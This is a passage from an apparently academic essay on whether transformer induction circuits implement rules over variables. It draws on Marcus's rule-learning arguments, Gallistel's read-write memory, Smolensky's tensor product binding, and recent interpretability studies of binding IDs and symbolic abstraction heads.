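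A defender of content-independent copying could also argue that models may fail to copy undertrained tokens because they have trouble reading or producing them, not because the copying rule fails. The repairs that Tang and colleagues compared give this some support, since replacing or adjusting the input often restores copying without changing the attention heads. But those repairs rely on tokens the model has already learned, either as replacements or as neighbours to blend with. A stronger test would add a completely new token, with input and output vectors well separated from all the others, and leave every head unchanged. If the circuit copied the new token as well as it copies familiar ones, its rule would extend beyond the tokens it had learned from.

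## Does the circuit operate over a variable?

A circuit that copied every token correctly, even new ones, might still not meet Marcus's definition of a rule. He requires an operation over variables, and a circuit could treat all tokens alike without having a variable that takes them as values.

### Marcus's criterion

In *Relations between Variables*, a variable is a placeholder such as "verb stem", an instance is something that fills it, such as "walk", and an operation over variables works on any instance, such as "add -ing". The operation only substitutes the instance for the placeholder, so the instance doesn't need to be familiar. English speakers, for example, can form "outgorbacheving" the first time they need it.

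Marcus concentrates on functions that apply to everything in their domain and never give two inputs the same output. His main example is the identity function, f(x) = x. Every new input to such a function needs a new output, so a system that handles new inputs can't have memorised the answers. Sorting numbers into odd and even has only two possible outputs, so success at it is weaker evidence about the mechanism.

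An ideal copy step computes the identity function, since it takes in "dax" and raises the logit of "dax". An ideal match step only sorts pairs of tokens into "same" and "different". Marcus's test is therefore more informative about copying than about matching.

### Why the network failed on odd numbers

Marcus trained a network to copy four-digit binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0, and it then usually turned 1111 into 1110. The network had an input unit and an output unit for each digit, with a layer of hidden units in between. The standard training method, backpropagation, changes each connection by this amount:

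- change in weight = learning rate × error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

The last input unit had an activity of 0 in every example, so this product was always 0 and the connections leading out of the unit never changed. The last output unit always had a target of 0, so training adjusted the connections leading into it to produce 0. Only that unit's own errors affected those connections, so what the other three units learned about copying had almost no effect on it. Marcus calls this training independence. He adds that the network's answer is mathematically sound, because a final 1 had a probability of zero in the training data.

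More training on the last digit doesn't solve the problem. Marcus trained another network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers (turning 1110 into 0001, for example) and to copy only the even ones, with an extra input unit to indicate the task. It still couldn't copy 1111, although many of its inversion examples had ended in 1.

Marcus accepts that neural networks can implement rules. He counts a network as implementing one if its connections pass every digit straight through, because that is essentially the same wiring as a computer's copy circuit. He argues that this kind of training won't find those connections from a restricted set of examples.

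Another of his tests is very close to an induction task. He took a network that predicts the next word, designed by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, and trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily". Given "a blicket is a", it failed to predict "blicket". Training it beforehand on sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket" didn't help.

An ideal induction circuit would get this right. At the second "a", it finds the word that followed the first "a" and copies "blicket". But it would make the same prediction after "a blicket is not a", so its success wouldn't show that it had learned what the training sentences have in common.

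### Why a transformer generalises further

*Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) describes a similar problem with judging whether two items are the same. People can do this for letters that weren't in their examples, but many learning algorithms can't, depending on how they encode the letters and how they learn. Suppose the examples show that AA and BB are good words and AB is a bad one, and the algorithm must then choose whether YY or YZ is the better word. If each letter position has its own input units, swapping the units for Y and Z in the second position turns YY into YZ but leaves every example unchanged. The examples therefore don't favor YY over YZ.

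A transformer uses the same embedding table at every position, so "blick" starts with the same vector both times. The match step can use this similarity even if the vector is random and untrained.

The copy step benefits from having many more tokens than dimensions. Marcus found that networks like his can extend the identity function to new inputs within what he calls the training space, but not beyond it. His training examples never varied in one of their four dimensions. A transformer, by contrast, has so many familiar tokens that their vectors probably cover every direction. If so, a rare token's vector is a new mixture of directions that the copy step already handles.

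Training independence still affects the model's first and last steps, where each token has its own input vector and often a separate output vector. Undertrained tokens correspond to the final 1 that never appeared in the training data for Marcus's network.

These failures to copy undertrained tokens count against the circuit if a rule must work for every token. But Marcus allows a rule to cover a limited class, as "add -ing" covers only verbs, so a defender could limit the copying rule to tokens with well-trained vectors. That limit would be circular if failure to copy were the only sign of an undertrained token, but Land and Bartolo flagged most of the failures in one model from the tokens' vectors alone.

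### The case for a variable

Millière and Buckner argue that the circuit contains something that works much like a variable. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. At the position of "dax", the previous-token head stores the identity of the preceding token in a particular subspace.
2. The head does this whatever the preceding token is.
3. A different head, in a later layer, reads that subspace.
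4. The circuit therefore stores a value in one step and uses it in another, which is crucial to computing with variables.
5. So the subspace functions rather like a variable in a program, and its value at "dax" is "blick".

The first two premises are idealisations, because a trained previous-token head also attends a little to other positions and probably can't store every token equally well.

The subspace itself serves as the placeholder, so the conclusion doesn't require the model to contain a symbol that means "previous token". Marcus accepts variables of this kind. In his simplest example, one input unit feeds one output unit through a connection with a weight of 1. The input unit is the variable, its level of activity is the instance, and the connection implements f(x) = x. He says this network has everything an operation over variables needs.

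### Read-write memory

Millière and Buckner's fourth premise draws partly on *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009) by the cognitive scientist C. R. Gallistel and A. P. King. According to *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a critical review of the book, they argue that many mental abilities need a memory that a system can write to and later read from, and that standard neuroscience does not allow for one. Gallistel and King say that this leaves variable binding an unsolved problem for neural networks.

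Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Memory*, illustrates the need with a desert ant that wanders in search of food and then runs straight home. If researchers catch the ant at the food and release it somewhere unfamiliar, it runs in the direction that would have led home from the food, then starts searching a metre or two past where the nest should have been. To do this, the ant must add each small movement to a running total, so it needs a memory that keeps the total and makes it available for the next addition. Gallistel (2021), in *The physical basis of memory*, adds that when the ant finds food, it copies the total to another memory location, which records where the food is.

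Gallistel argues that the strength of a connection between neurons can't store such a total. The receiving neuron gets the incoming signal multiplied by the connection's strength. If it receives 6, the signal might have been 2 and the strength 3, or the reverse, so the neuron can't recover the stored number. Gallistel (2008) contrasts the connection with a computer's memory register, which incoming signals write to and computations read from, in *Learning and Representation*.

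A transformer's weights resemble connection strengths, but its residual stream works more like a register. The previous-token head writes "blick" into the stream at "dax", and the induction head reads it there, without any change to the weights. Gallistel is mainly interested in memories that last for days or years, and this one lasts only while the model processes the prompt, but the induction circuit doesn't need it to last longer.

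*Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* agrees that abilities like the ant's need a read-write memory, but disputes that networks lack one. It points out that Gallistel and King themselves mention two ways to build one from neurons, using either activity that keeps circulating or connection strengths. It adds that a digital computer is a very specialised neural network. Transformers support the review's point that a network can have such a memory, though they don't show how brains store anything.

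### Indirect addressing

Millière and Buckner also call the circuit "somewhat analogous" to indirect addressing, in which a computer finds a value through a stored address. Suppose memory location 5 contains the number 12, and location 12 contains "dax". Fetching directly from location 5 gives 12, while fetching indirectly gives "dax". If location 5 later points to a location that contains "wug", the same indirect fetch gives "wug". *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* explains that this keeps the machinery separate from particular values, so a program doesn't need a dedicated procedure for each pairing of input and output.

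The ordinary induction circuit shares this advantage, but it stores a label rather than an address. The label is the word "blick" in the stream at "dax", and the induction head searches for it. The pointer version that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2 is closer to indirect addressing because it stores a position.

The comparison with programs also suggests another candidate for the variable. Millière and Buckner treat the subspace as the variable and "blick" as its value, but in a program with the line "blick = dax", "blick" would be the variable and "dax" its value. The circuit's behaviour fits this description too, since it returns "dax" when "blick" comes up again.

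But a program can also replace a variable's value. After the lines "blick = dax" and "blick = wug", the variable holds only "wug". If a prompt contains "blick dax" and later "blick wug", the residual stream holds both records, because later text can't change what the model computed at earlier positions. Some heads favour the latest match, and such a head would usually return "wug" as the program does, but it would select the later record without erasing the earlier one.

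### A fixed slot and two operations

Training fixes what the previous-token subspace stores, whereas a programmer can create a new variable at any time. A head that attends by position alone stores the preceding token in every prompt, and no instruction in the prompt can make it store the subject of the sentence instead.

This limit doesn't disqualify the circuit on Marcus's criterion, since his one-unit network also has a single permanent slot. The circuit always records the same relation, but every new token in the prompt adds a binding.

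The circuit also has only two operations, comparing and copying. It can't add two values or find the larger one. But Marcus gives "copy" and "compare" as his examples of a computer's basic instructions, and he suspects that the brain has a similar set. The greater limitation is that the circuit always makes one comparison and then one copy.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* trained a transformer on 17-line programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", followed by a query such as "w". To answer 2, the model has to go from w to j, from j to k and from k to 2, while ignoring irrelevant lines. A single induction step would stop at j. The model got more than 99.9% of new programs right, with chains of up to four steps. One attention head helped with both the second and the third step, which suggests that the model reuses some components across steps.

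The researchers also tested whether the model stores names and numbers separately. They found 10 directions in the residual stream that carried a line's number and 26 that carried its variable name. When they replaced the values along only one of these sets with values from a different program, the intervention succeeded 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

A similar experiment would be a good test of Millière and Buckner's argument. Researchers could replace "blick" with "wug" in the previous-token subspace at "dax" and leave everything else unchanged. If the subspace works like a variable, the model should predict "dax" after "wug" and no longer after "blick". The same should hold for almost any words.

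The program experiment doesn't fully meet Marcus's criterion, because its test programs used the same 26 letters as its training programs. The model also kept a shortcut from earlier in training. When the answer was on the first line, it often sent the number straight to the end of the program without following the chain. A model can therefore have a general mechanism for variables without always using it.

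### Matching by degrees

The match step works by similarity rather than the exact equality test a program would use, so a token whose vector is close to the right one can receive a good share of the attention.

An operation over variables should be equally accurate whichever tokens it compares, but this circuit's accuracy depends on the tokens. Some of this variation is unavoidable because a head has limited capacity. Graded values are not a problem in themselves, since Marcus's one-unit network works with any level of activity.

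A digital computer runs on voltages that vary slightly, but it keeps turning them back into clean 0s and 1s. Softmax does something similar in the induction circuit by suppressing weak matches. It can't reliably separate two tokens that have nearly the same vector, so the circuit only approximates a test for identity.

### Contents without a variable

The circuit's behavior can be described with variables: if the token before position j is the same as the current token, predict the token at j. This doesn't show that the circuit represents any variables, since equations with variables also describe how a stone falls, and a stone represents nothing.

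Whether the circuit operates over a variable depends on the definition. If a variable must be a representation whose content is still to be specified, as on Shea's definition, the subspace doesn't contain one, because at "dax" it holds "blick" and nothing more general. If a variable can be a place that different instances fill, as in Marcus's one-unit network, the subspace qualifies.

The choice of definition affects how much the circuit can explain. Someone who knows algebra can work with x before learning its value, for example by simplifying an equation that contains it. The induction circuit can't do anything like this. It applies its rule to the tokens in the prompt, but it has no representation of the rule to examine or change. It might explain how a network follows a general rule, but not how anyone reasons about one.

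In a talk abstract published by the Australian National University, Millière argues that modern networks do more than implement a classical architecture. He thinks they perform content-independent computations on structured representations, but build these representations by combining vectors instead of joining separate symbols through classical variable binding. He doesn't claim that networks contain classical variables. If he is right, the circuit's differences from a program aren't necessarily defects.

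### A sceptical view of the format

In *What do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Colin Klein (2025) doubts that transformers can support much structure. He asks what format their representations have, and defines a format by the operations it allows and what those operations leave unchanged. A list has an order, which a set lacks, and a tree or graph has more structure than a list. He thinks human language needs more structure than a list provides.

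Klein points out that a transformer's basic operations ignore order, so without added information about position the residual stream is like a bag of tiles. Language models also use masking, which gives the stream an order by preventing each position from using anything later in the text. As a result, the model's computation at "fish" is the same in "To fish, you need a rod", where it is a verb, and "To fish, you are a giant", where it is a noun. Klein concludes that the stream probably supports a list and no richer structure.

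He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because a later position could in principle hold the structure of everything before it. He sees no obvious way for a transformer to do that. The model that follows chains of assignments passes information forward from line to line, which weakens his doubt a little, but a chain is much simpler than the structure of a sentence.

If Klein's conclusion is correct, it would limit what the circuit can bind, but the circuit could still bind some things. To copy what came after "blick", the circuit needs only the order of the tokens and a record of which ones were adjacent.

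His own account of formats supports a modest claim about structure. He cites a programming textbook on which any procedures that can join two items and return each of them count as making a pair. The previous-token head adds "blick" to the position that already holds "dax", and the match step can then use "blick" separately from the "dax" that the copy step uses. To the extent that this works for all tokens, the residual stream at that position holds a pair. But the circuit doesn't build pairs out of other pairs, as a program would to build a tree.

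### What a full variable requires

The first five requirements in the table are Marcus's, and the other four come from the comparison with computer memory and programs. The circuit comes close to meeting Marcus's five, falling short mainly because it treats tokens unevenly, but it lacks most of what makes variables useful to a programmer.

| Requirement | Does the circuit meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
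| A variable is distinct from its instances | Yes, on Marcus's definition | The subspace is the variable, and the vector in it is the instance |
| The system can represent relationships between variables | Yes, but only two | The match step tests for sameness, and the copy step approximates f(x) = x |
| The system can bind an instance to a variable | Yes | The previous-token head writes a value at every position |
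| Operations apply to any instance | Partly | Copying works for most trained tokens, with varying accuracy, but often fails for undertrained ones |
| The system can learn relationships from examples | Yes, in training | The circuit can't learn a new relationship from a prompt |
| Storage is separate from use | Yes | One head writes the value and a later head reads it |
| A new value can replace an old one | No | Both records stay in the residual stream |
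| The system can create new variables | No | Training fixes what the subspace records |
| Values can have complex structure | No | The basic circuit stores and copies single tokens |

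## Previous-token information as a role and its filler

After the previous-token head has run, the vector at "dax" contains information about two tokens, "dax" and "blick". If the model just added the two tokens' vectors, the total would be the same for "dax blick" as for "blick dax". Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the need to represent which item is in which position, as well as which items are present. McCoy and colleagues give the example of "cats chase dogs", whose word vectors have the same sum as those of "dogs chase cats".

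One solution is to treat a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the string "aba", the roles are first, second and third letter, and the fillers are a, b and a. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) showed how to encode such a structure as a vector. This work began as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

### Binding by multiplication

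In a tensor product representation, every role and every filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each entry of the filler's vector by each entry of the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers. It then adds up the grids for all the pairs:

- structure = filler 1 ⊗ role 1 + filler 2 ⊗ role 2 + …

Suppose "dax" is (1, 2) and "blick" is (3, 1). The role "current token" is (1, 0), and the role "previous token" is (1, 1).

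- "dax" as current token: rows (1, 0) and (2, 0)
- "blick" as previous token: rows (3, 3) and (1, 1)
- sum: rows (4, 3) and (3, 1)

If the two tokens were swapped, the rows of the sum would be (4, 1) and (3, 2), so the sum depends on their order.

To recover the previous token, the network needs an unbinding vector whose dot product is 1 with the previous-token role vector and 0 with the current-token role vector. Here that vector is (0, 1), and its dot products with the two rows of the sum are 3 and 1, which gives "blick" exactly. The unbinding vector for the current token is (1, −1), which gives (1, 2), the vector for "dax". Smolensky proved that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

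A simpler method unbinds with the role vector itself. Unbinding with (1, 1) gives (7, 4), which is twice "blick" plus "dax". The wrong filler appears at half the strength of the right one because the two role vectors are not orthogonal.

### The previous-token head as a binding operation

In the idealised two-layer model, the previous-token head does something very similar. Writing e(j) for the vector of the token at position j, and P for the head's output-value matrix, shortens the earlier formula for the residual stream to:

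- x(j) = e(j) + P e(j−1)

The head uses the same P whatever the previous token is. The previous token is the filler, and multiplying its vector by P marks its role as "token before this one". The current token's vector enters the residual stream unchanged, which is enough to mark its role.

This formula is an exact case of what McCoy and colleagues call a linearly transformed tensor product representation, in which one fixed matrix acts on the summed grids. If the two role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), binding places the two token vectors side by side. A fixed matrix can then leave the first unchanged, multiply the second by P and add the results. The K Q M K example is even simpler because each role has its own subspace. Smolensky calls this a role register representation.

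The match step tests the filler of the previous-token role without extracting it. If W is the induction head's query-key matrix, the match term is e(i)ᵀ W P e(j−1). When W undoes the effect of P, this term is the dot product of e(i), the current token at i, and e(j−1), the filler of the previous-token role at j. The copy step is closer to unbinding because it extracts the filler of the current-token role at "dax" and ignores the filler of the previous-token role.

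Smolensky's guarantee of exact recovery doesn't carry over to the circuit. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, token vectors can vary in all 768, and a 64-dimensional head can add as many as 64 more independent numbers. No linear operation can separate 832 independent numbers after the model has summed them into 768 dimensions. The circuit can still work because the vocabulary is finite and the match step only needs to rank the right position first.

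Trained heads also mix other tokens into the filler. If the previous-token head puts 80% of its attention on the preceding token and the rest on neighbouring tokens, the slot at "dax" holds a blend in which "blick" has a weight of 0.8. In the talk abstract on the Australian National University's website, Millière describes attention as enabling "fuzzy variable binding", and this blending is one way the binding is fuzzy.

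The comparison is only an analogy for how the model produces these vectors, because no step in the circuit multiplies a filler by a role vector. The role exists only in the weights of P, so the model can't pass it from one step to another as it can pass a token. McCoy and colleagues likewise describe the structure of networks' vectors without claiming that networks compute tensor products. In larger models, feedforward layers also transform the stream, so the formula for x(j) is only approximate.

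### What connects the two tokens

The formula binds each token to a role, but it doesn't multiply "blick" by "dax". The two are connected only because they are in the same position's vector.

In an example from Smolensky, a network represents the pairs "ab" and "cd" by adding everything into one vector, using the roles "first" and "second". The sum is the same as for "ad" and "cb", so it doesn't record which letters were paired. Smolensky solves this by defining roles by neighbours, so that "a" fills the role "left of b" and "c" fills the role "left of d". A transformer avoids the problem by keeping a separate vector for each position.

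McCoy and colleagues tested neighbour-based roles in seven language models. They gave the models lists of three to five words and studied the vector at the full stop, from which a separately trained network could usually reconstruct the list. They then replaced this vector with a tensor product approximation. Approximations that defined each word's role by its distance from both ends of the list worked well. Those that used the preceding word as the role did much worse, despite having 301 possible roles instead of 12. This doesn't count against the role-filler reading of the induction circuit, because the vector at the full stop has to summarise a whole list, while the vector at "dax" has to record only one pair.

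### Repeated tokens and overlapping roles

When a token follows itself, it fills both roles. At the second K in K K, the stream holds e(K) + P e(K). The two copies stay distinct as long as P moves K into different directions. In the numerical example, binding (1, 2) to both roles gives the rows (2, 1) and (4, 2), and applying either unbinding vector recovers (1, 2).

In the prompt K K M K, K fills the previous-token role at positions 2 and 3. At the last K, the induction head therefore splits its attention between those positions, which hold K and M, the two tokens that have followed K. Without roles, every position would match, because each has K as its current token, its previous token or both.

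Overlap between roles is a bigger problem. In K Q M K, suppose a K in the current-token role produces half the match score of a K in the previous-token role. Both K positions then score 2.5 instead of 0. Attention to Q falls from 98% to 85%, and about 14% goes to the Ks, so the head partly copies K, the token it was searching for, instead of Q. Training could remove this error by giving the head the equivalent of an unbinding vector, if the two roles differ enough.

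Smolensky also calculated how interference grows with the number of roles. If role vectors point in random directions in N dimensions, the average size of one role's intrusion into another is about √(2 / (π(N − 1))), or 0.10 when N = 64. At about 11 fillers, the expected total intrusion, added up without regard to sign, is as large as the correct filler. The real limit on the number of fillers is higher because errors with opposite signs partly cancel. Two roles are well within this limit, but a circuit that matches long prefixes needs a role for each earlier token, so interference could limit the length of those prefixes.

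### Nested structures and new roles

In Smolensky's scheme, a filler or a role can itself be a structure. Two previous-token heads in different layers could produce something similar. Suppose the second head has the matrix R and copies everything that the stream holds one position back. It adds:

- R [ e(j−1) + P e(j−2) ] = R e(j−1) + R P e(j−2)

The product R P marks a nested role, "the token before the token before this one". With tensor products, each level of nesting makes the representation larger. If every vector has 10 entries, one binding takes 100 numbers and a binding inside a binding takes 1,000. The attention heads avoid this growth by compressing every level into the same 64 dimensions, which makes more deeply nested tokens harder to recover. Each level of nesting also requires another layer.

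The circuit handles new fillers more easily than new roles. Smolensky points out that a network with a separate register for each role can accept unlimited fillers but only a fixed number of roles. A network whose role vectors are spread over shared units can bind a filler to a new role as soon as it receives a vector for that role. The induction circuit is like the first kind of network because training fixes its roles.

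### A separate unit for every pair

Instead of general roles, a network could use a separate unit for each combination of role and token, such as "the previous token is 'blick'". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need 50,000 units for this role alone. Nothing it learned about "blick" as the current token would help it represent "blick" as the previous token.

McCoy and colleagues tested for this kind of representation by withholding some combinations when fitting their tensor product approximations. For example, the fitting data might include C in other positions and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. If the network had an unrelated unit for each combination, the approximation could place the withheld letters only by chance. With three such letters, it would place them all correctly one time in six.

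The approximations did much better than this for nearly all the small networks that McCoy and colleagues had trained to rearrange letters, and also for large language models' summaries of lists and sentences. The networks' own training data included the withheld combinations, so the result is evidence about how the networks represent combinations but doesn't test whether they can handle new ones.

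A previous-token head with 64 dimensions can't give each of 50,000 tokens its own dimension. If it could, and tokens had one-hot vectors, P could assign every token an arbitrary code, and multiplying by P would amount to looking up a column in a table. Instead, tokens have to share directions, which makes exact copying difficult and means the head must treat similar token vectors similarly.

### Binding IDs

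Language models also bind words that aren't neighbours. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They found that the models mark each pair with binding IDs, which are vectors added at the positions of the name and the country:

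- vector at "Bob" = content of "Bob" + name ID for the second pair
- vector at "Thailand" = content of "Thailand" + country ID for the second pair

To answer the question, the model looks for the country whose ID goes with Bob's.

The best evidence comes from an experiment on Meta's LLaMA-30b. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second IDs by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the two countries' IDs without changing the countries' identities. Before the swap, the model matched names to countries correctly at least 99% of the time. Afterward, it gave the original answers at most 3% of the time. Swapping the names' IDs had the same effect, and swapping both restored the original answers. Replacing the ID difference with random vectors changed almost nothing.

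The IDs don't seem to just encode position. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information to make the two names or the two countries appear to have swapped places, the model's answers hardly changed. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

The position of "dax" receives a copy of "blick", but the position of "Thailand" needs no copy of "Bob" because the positions of "Bob" and "Thailand" have matching IDs. This allows binding over a distance, but each pair needs a different ID, and Feng and Steinhardt found that models have more trouble telling IDs apart when their vectors are close together. Both mechanisms depend on separate positions. If a model added both names and both IDs into one vector, the sum would not show which ID belonged to which name. Smolensky's multiplication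 solves this problem.

### A transformer built from rules

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) apply roles and fillers directly to transformers. They wrote a program of if-then rules for completing patterns and compiled it into the weights of a slightly modified transformer. In one task, the prompt shows B C V D E turning into D E V B C, and the network has to turn F G V J K L into J K L V F G.

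In their design, each subspace of the residual stream is a variable, or role, and the vector in it is the value, or filler. Query-key matching tests a rule's condition, and the value vectors carry out its action. One variable, s*, holds the symbol from the previous position. After the network has written J, it finds the next symbol with a rule that, slightly simplified, is:

- Condition: s* at position n is the same as the current symbol at position N.
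- Action: replace the symbol at N with the symbol at n, which becomes the next output.

Other conditions keep the search within the right part of the prompt. Smolensky and colleagues say that an induction head performs this same operation, though theirs is all-or-nothing and a trained head only raises a probability. Their network also needs more abstract rules to decide which group of symbols comes next.

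Their main design gives each variable separate units, but the method doesn't require this. In the appendices to the paper's journal version, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) show that roles can share units if the role vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The dot product of a query and a key is then the sum, over all roles, of the dot products of their fillers. If the fillers also have length 1, dividing by the number of roles in the query gives a score of 1 only when every filler matches. Smolensky and colleagues suggest that trained transformers may do something similar with such distributed vectors.

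That remains a conjecture, because a hand-built network shows only what transformers can compute, which may differ from what they learn. When Smolensky and colleagues trained three ordinary transformers on pattern completion, the models completed between 86% and almost 100% of new prompts correctly if the symbols were familiar. Accuracy fell below 1% when the groups to be moved consisted of symbols the models had seen only in very simple training examples that repeated a single symbol. The models had evidently not learned rules that work for any filler, although the scores don't show whether copying or a more abstract step failed.

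### Whether this is only bookkeeping

Smolensky and colleagues describe the rules that keep s* up to date as "book-keeping". A sceptic could say the same of the previous-token head, because it only shifts information along by one position. An audio delay also holds earlier sound, but nobody would say that it binds a filler to a role.

The record becomes a binding because of how later steps use it. The induction head searches for a token in the previous-token role but copies one in the current-token role, so the same token has different effects in different roles. An audio delay has no later step that treats the two sounds differently, but adding such a step would make its record a binding too.

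The ablations of heads that attend one token back are some evidence that later heads use the record, but they don't show that the model distinguishes the two roles. To show that, researchers would need to change a token's role while keeping the token the same.

McCoy and colleagues made such changes in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the part of the model's vectors that represented "polite" as describing the object and added the part for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, including changes to both fillers and roles, the model gave the intended output about 90% of the time. When they edited only the vectors at the word itself, changes of filler still worked almost as well, but changes of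 role worked much less often, evidently because information about a word's role was also spread over other positions.

Researchers could test the induction circuit with a similar edit, changing the vector at "dax" so that "dax" fills the previous-token role and "blick" the current-token role. If later steps use these as bindings, the model should now predict "blick" after "dax". If later steps did not use the record, editing the previous-token role would not change where the induction head attends.

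The role "token before this one" is very simple. It depends only on order, so the head can assign it without analysing the sentence, whereas finding the subject of a verb requires some analysis of grammar. GPT-OSS's subject and object roles show that a language model can bind words to richer roles, but the basic induction circuit has no access to them.

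## From repeated tokens to abstract patterns

Suppose a prompt reads "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe" and a model has to supply the next syllable. Most people would say "wo", because the third syllable of each group repeats the first. The basic induction circuit can't find this answer because it copies what followed an earlier "fe", and the prompt doesn't contain one. Matching a longer stretch doesn't help, since "wo fe" hasn't appeared before either.

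This pattern, usually written ABA, depends on which positions hold the same syllable, whatever that syllable is. A procedure for continuing it can therefore pass the renaming test, as copying can. Literal induction fails here because it compares the wrong things, and it would fail with any other syllables too.

### Infants and made-up syllables

The syllables come from *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), a study by Marcus and three colleagues. For two minutes, infants heard three-syllable sentences that all followed one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). They then heard sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while the researchers timed how long they looked towards the sound. Infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the pattern was new and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer for the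 new pattern.

Two further experiments, with 16 infants each, tested simpler explanations. One used different syllables, so that infants couldn't rely on a regular sequence of consonant types. The other compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so infants couldn't tell them apart just by noticing that something had repeated. The results were about the same. Because every test syllable was new, infants couldn't have used the probability of one syllable following another, and Marcus and colleagues concluded that the infants had extracted a rule over variables. The infants' task was easier than completing the prompt above, though, because they heard complete sentences and didn't have to supply a missing syllable.

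Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman gave the best-known associationist reply the same year. They first trained a network to report whether each syllable matched the one before, arguing that infants also come to the experiment with months of experience. After training on the infants' sentences, the network could tell the patterns apart in new syllables. Marcus objected that the pretraining relied on an outside teacher that already applied a rule, giving one signal when two syllables matched and another when they didn't. The dispute is partly about where a network's sensitivity to sameness comes from, and a network that learns only by predicting text has no such teacher.

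### From syllables to roles and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) investigated how language models solve this problem. Each prompt contained two complete groups of random tokens and an unfinished third, with a caret between items and a line break after each group. Llama-3.1 70B completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

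Literal induction would mislead in this layout. The prompt ends with a caret, and the five earlier carets precede "ti", "ga", "na", "li" and "fe". An ideal head that matches only one token would divide its attention among those five syllables and give none to "wo".

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head work in sequence:

| Kind of head | Attends from | Attends to | What it moves |
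|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction, in early layers | The third item of a complete group | The earlier item that is the same | That item's place in the group |
| Symbolic induction, in middle layers | The end of the prompt | The third item of each complete group | The role recorded there |
| Retrieval, in later layers | The end of the prompt | The item with that role in the unfinished group | The token itself |

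The first step removes the syllables' identities. At the second "ga", a symbol abstraction head attends to the first "ga" and records that it came first in its group. The head does the same at the second "li". At the second "ti" in "ga ti ti", it would instead record that the first "ti" came second. The output depends on which items match, so two groups with no syllable in common can produce the same role, A or B.

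This step resembles the pointer version of induction, but the position it passes on is relative to the group, so it can carry over from one group to the next.

### Changing the role while keeping the answer

To test this account, Yang and colleagues needed to separate a role from the token that fills it. They patched activity between pairs of prompts like these:

- ABA: ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe
- ABB: ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo

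The correct answer to both prompts is "wo", which has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. If a head's output encodes the token, copying it from the second prompt into the first should not change the answer. If it encodes the role, the model should instead repeat the second item of the unfinished group, "fe". Patching at the third items identified symbol abstraction heads, and patching at the end of the prompt identified symbolic induction heads.

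The test for retrieval heads used two prompts with the same ABA pattern but with the last two tokens swapped. A head that carries the token should then change the answer from "wo" to "fe".

They measured each effect as a change in the gap between two logits:

- effect = [ logit of "fe" − logit of "wo" ] after patching − the same difference before patching

In Llama-3.1 70B, the strongest single heads had effects of roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. An effect of 1 multiplies the odds of "fe" against "wo" by about 2.7, which would rarely overturn a confident answer.

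Ablation had a larger effect because it disabled many heads together. As Yang and colleagues disabled heads of any one kind, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the correct answer fell quickly towards zero. When they disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to reduce the probability as much.

A simple classifier was trained to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs. On prompts made of entirely different tokens, it was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. The outputs still carried some information about the tokens themselves, but the part that encodes the roles generalises well.

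Symbolic induction heads seem to find their target by looking for the corresponding place in earlier groups. This is closer to lookup by location than to the match step of ordinary induction, which would find the target by the role before it, so the analogy is looser than the name suggests. Yang and colleagues tested the two possibilities with the four-item patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC, which separate an item's place in its group from the preceding role. They compared how similar the heads' keys were across prompts with the similarities predicted by place and by preceding role. The correlation was 0.73 for place and 0.29 for preceding role, and the queries gave a similar result.

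### Other models and other relations

Yang and colleagues found the same three kinds of head in all nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models they tested, and these models were nearly perfect when given ten examples. Four GPT-2 models did poorly, and they had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. GPT-2 does have induction heads, so the ability to copy literal tokens evidently isn't enough for a model to complete abstract patterns reliably.

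Small models can learn such patterns too. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) trained small models on sequences built from abstract templates, and even a two-layer model learned to continue them. GPT-2's difficulty may therefore be due as much to its training as to its size.

A model can also have the mechanism before it uses it well. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families as the number of examples grew. Patching activations between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% with one example in the prompt, and from 1% to 56% with none. The examples seem to supply input to a circuit that training has already built.

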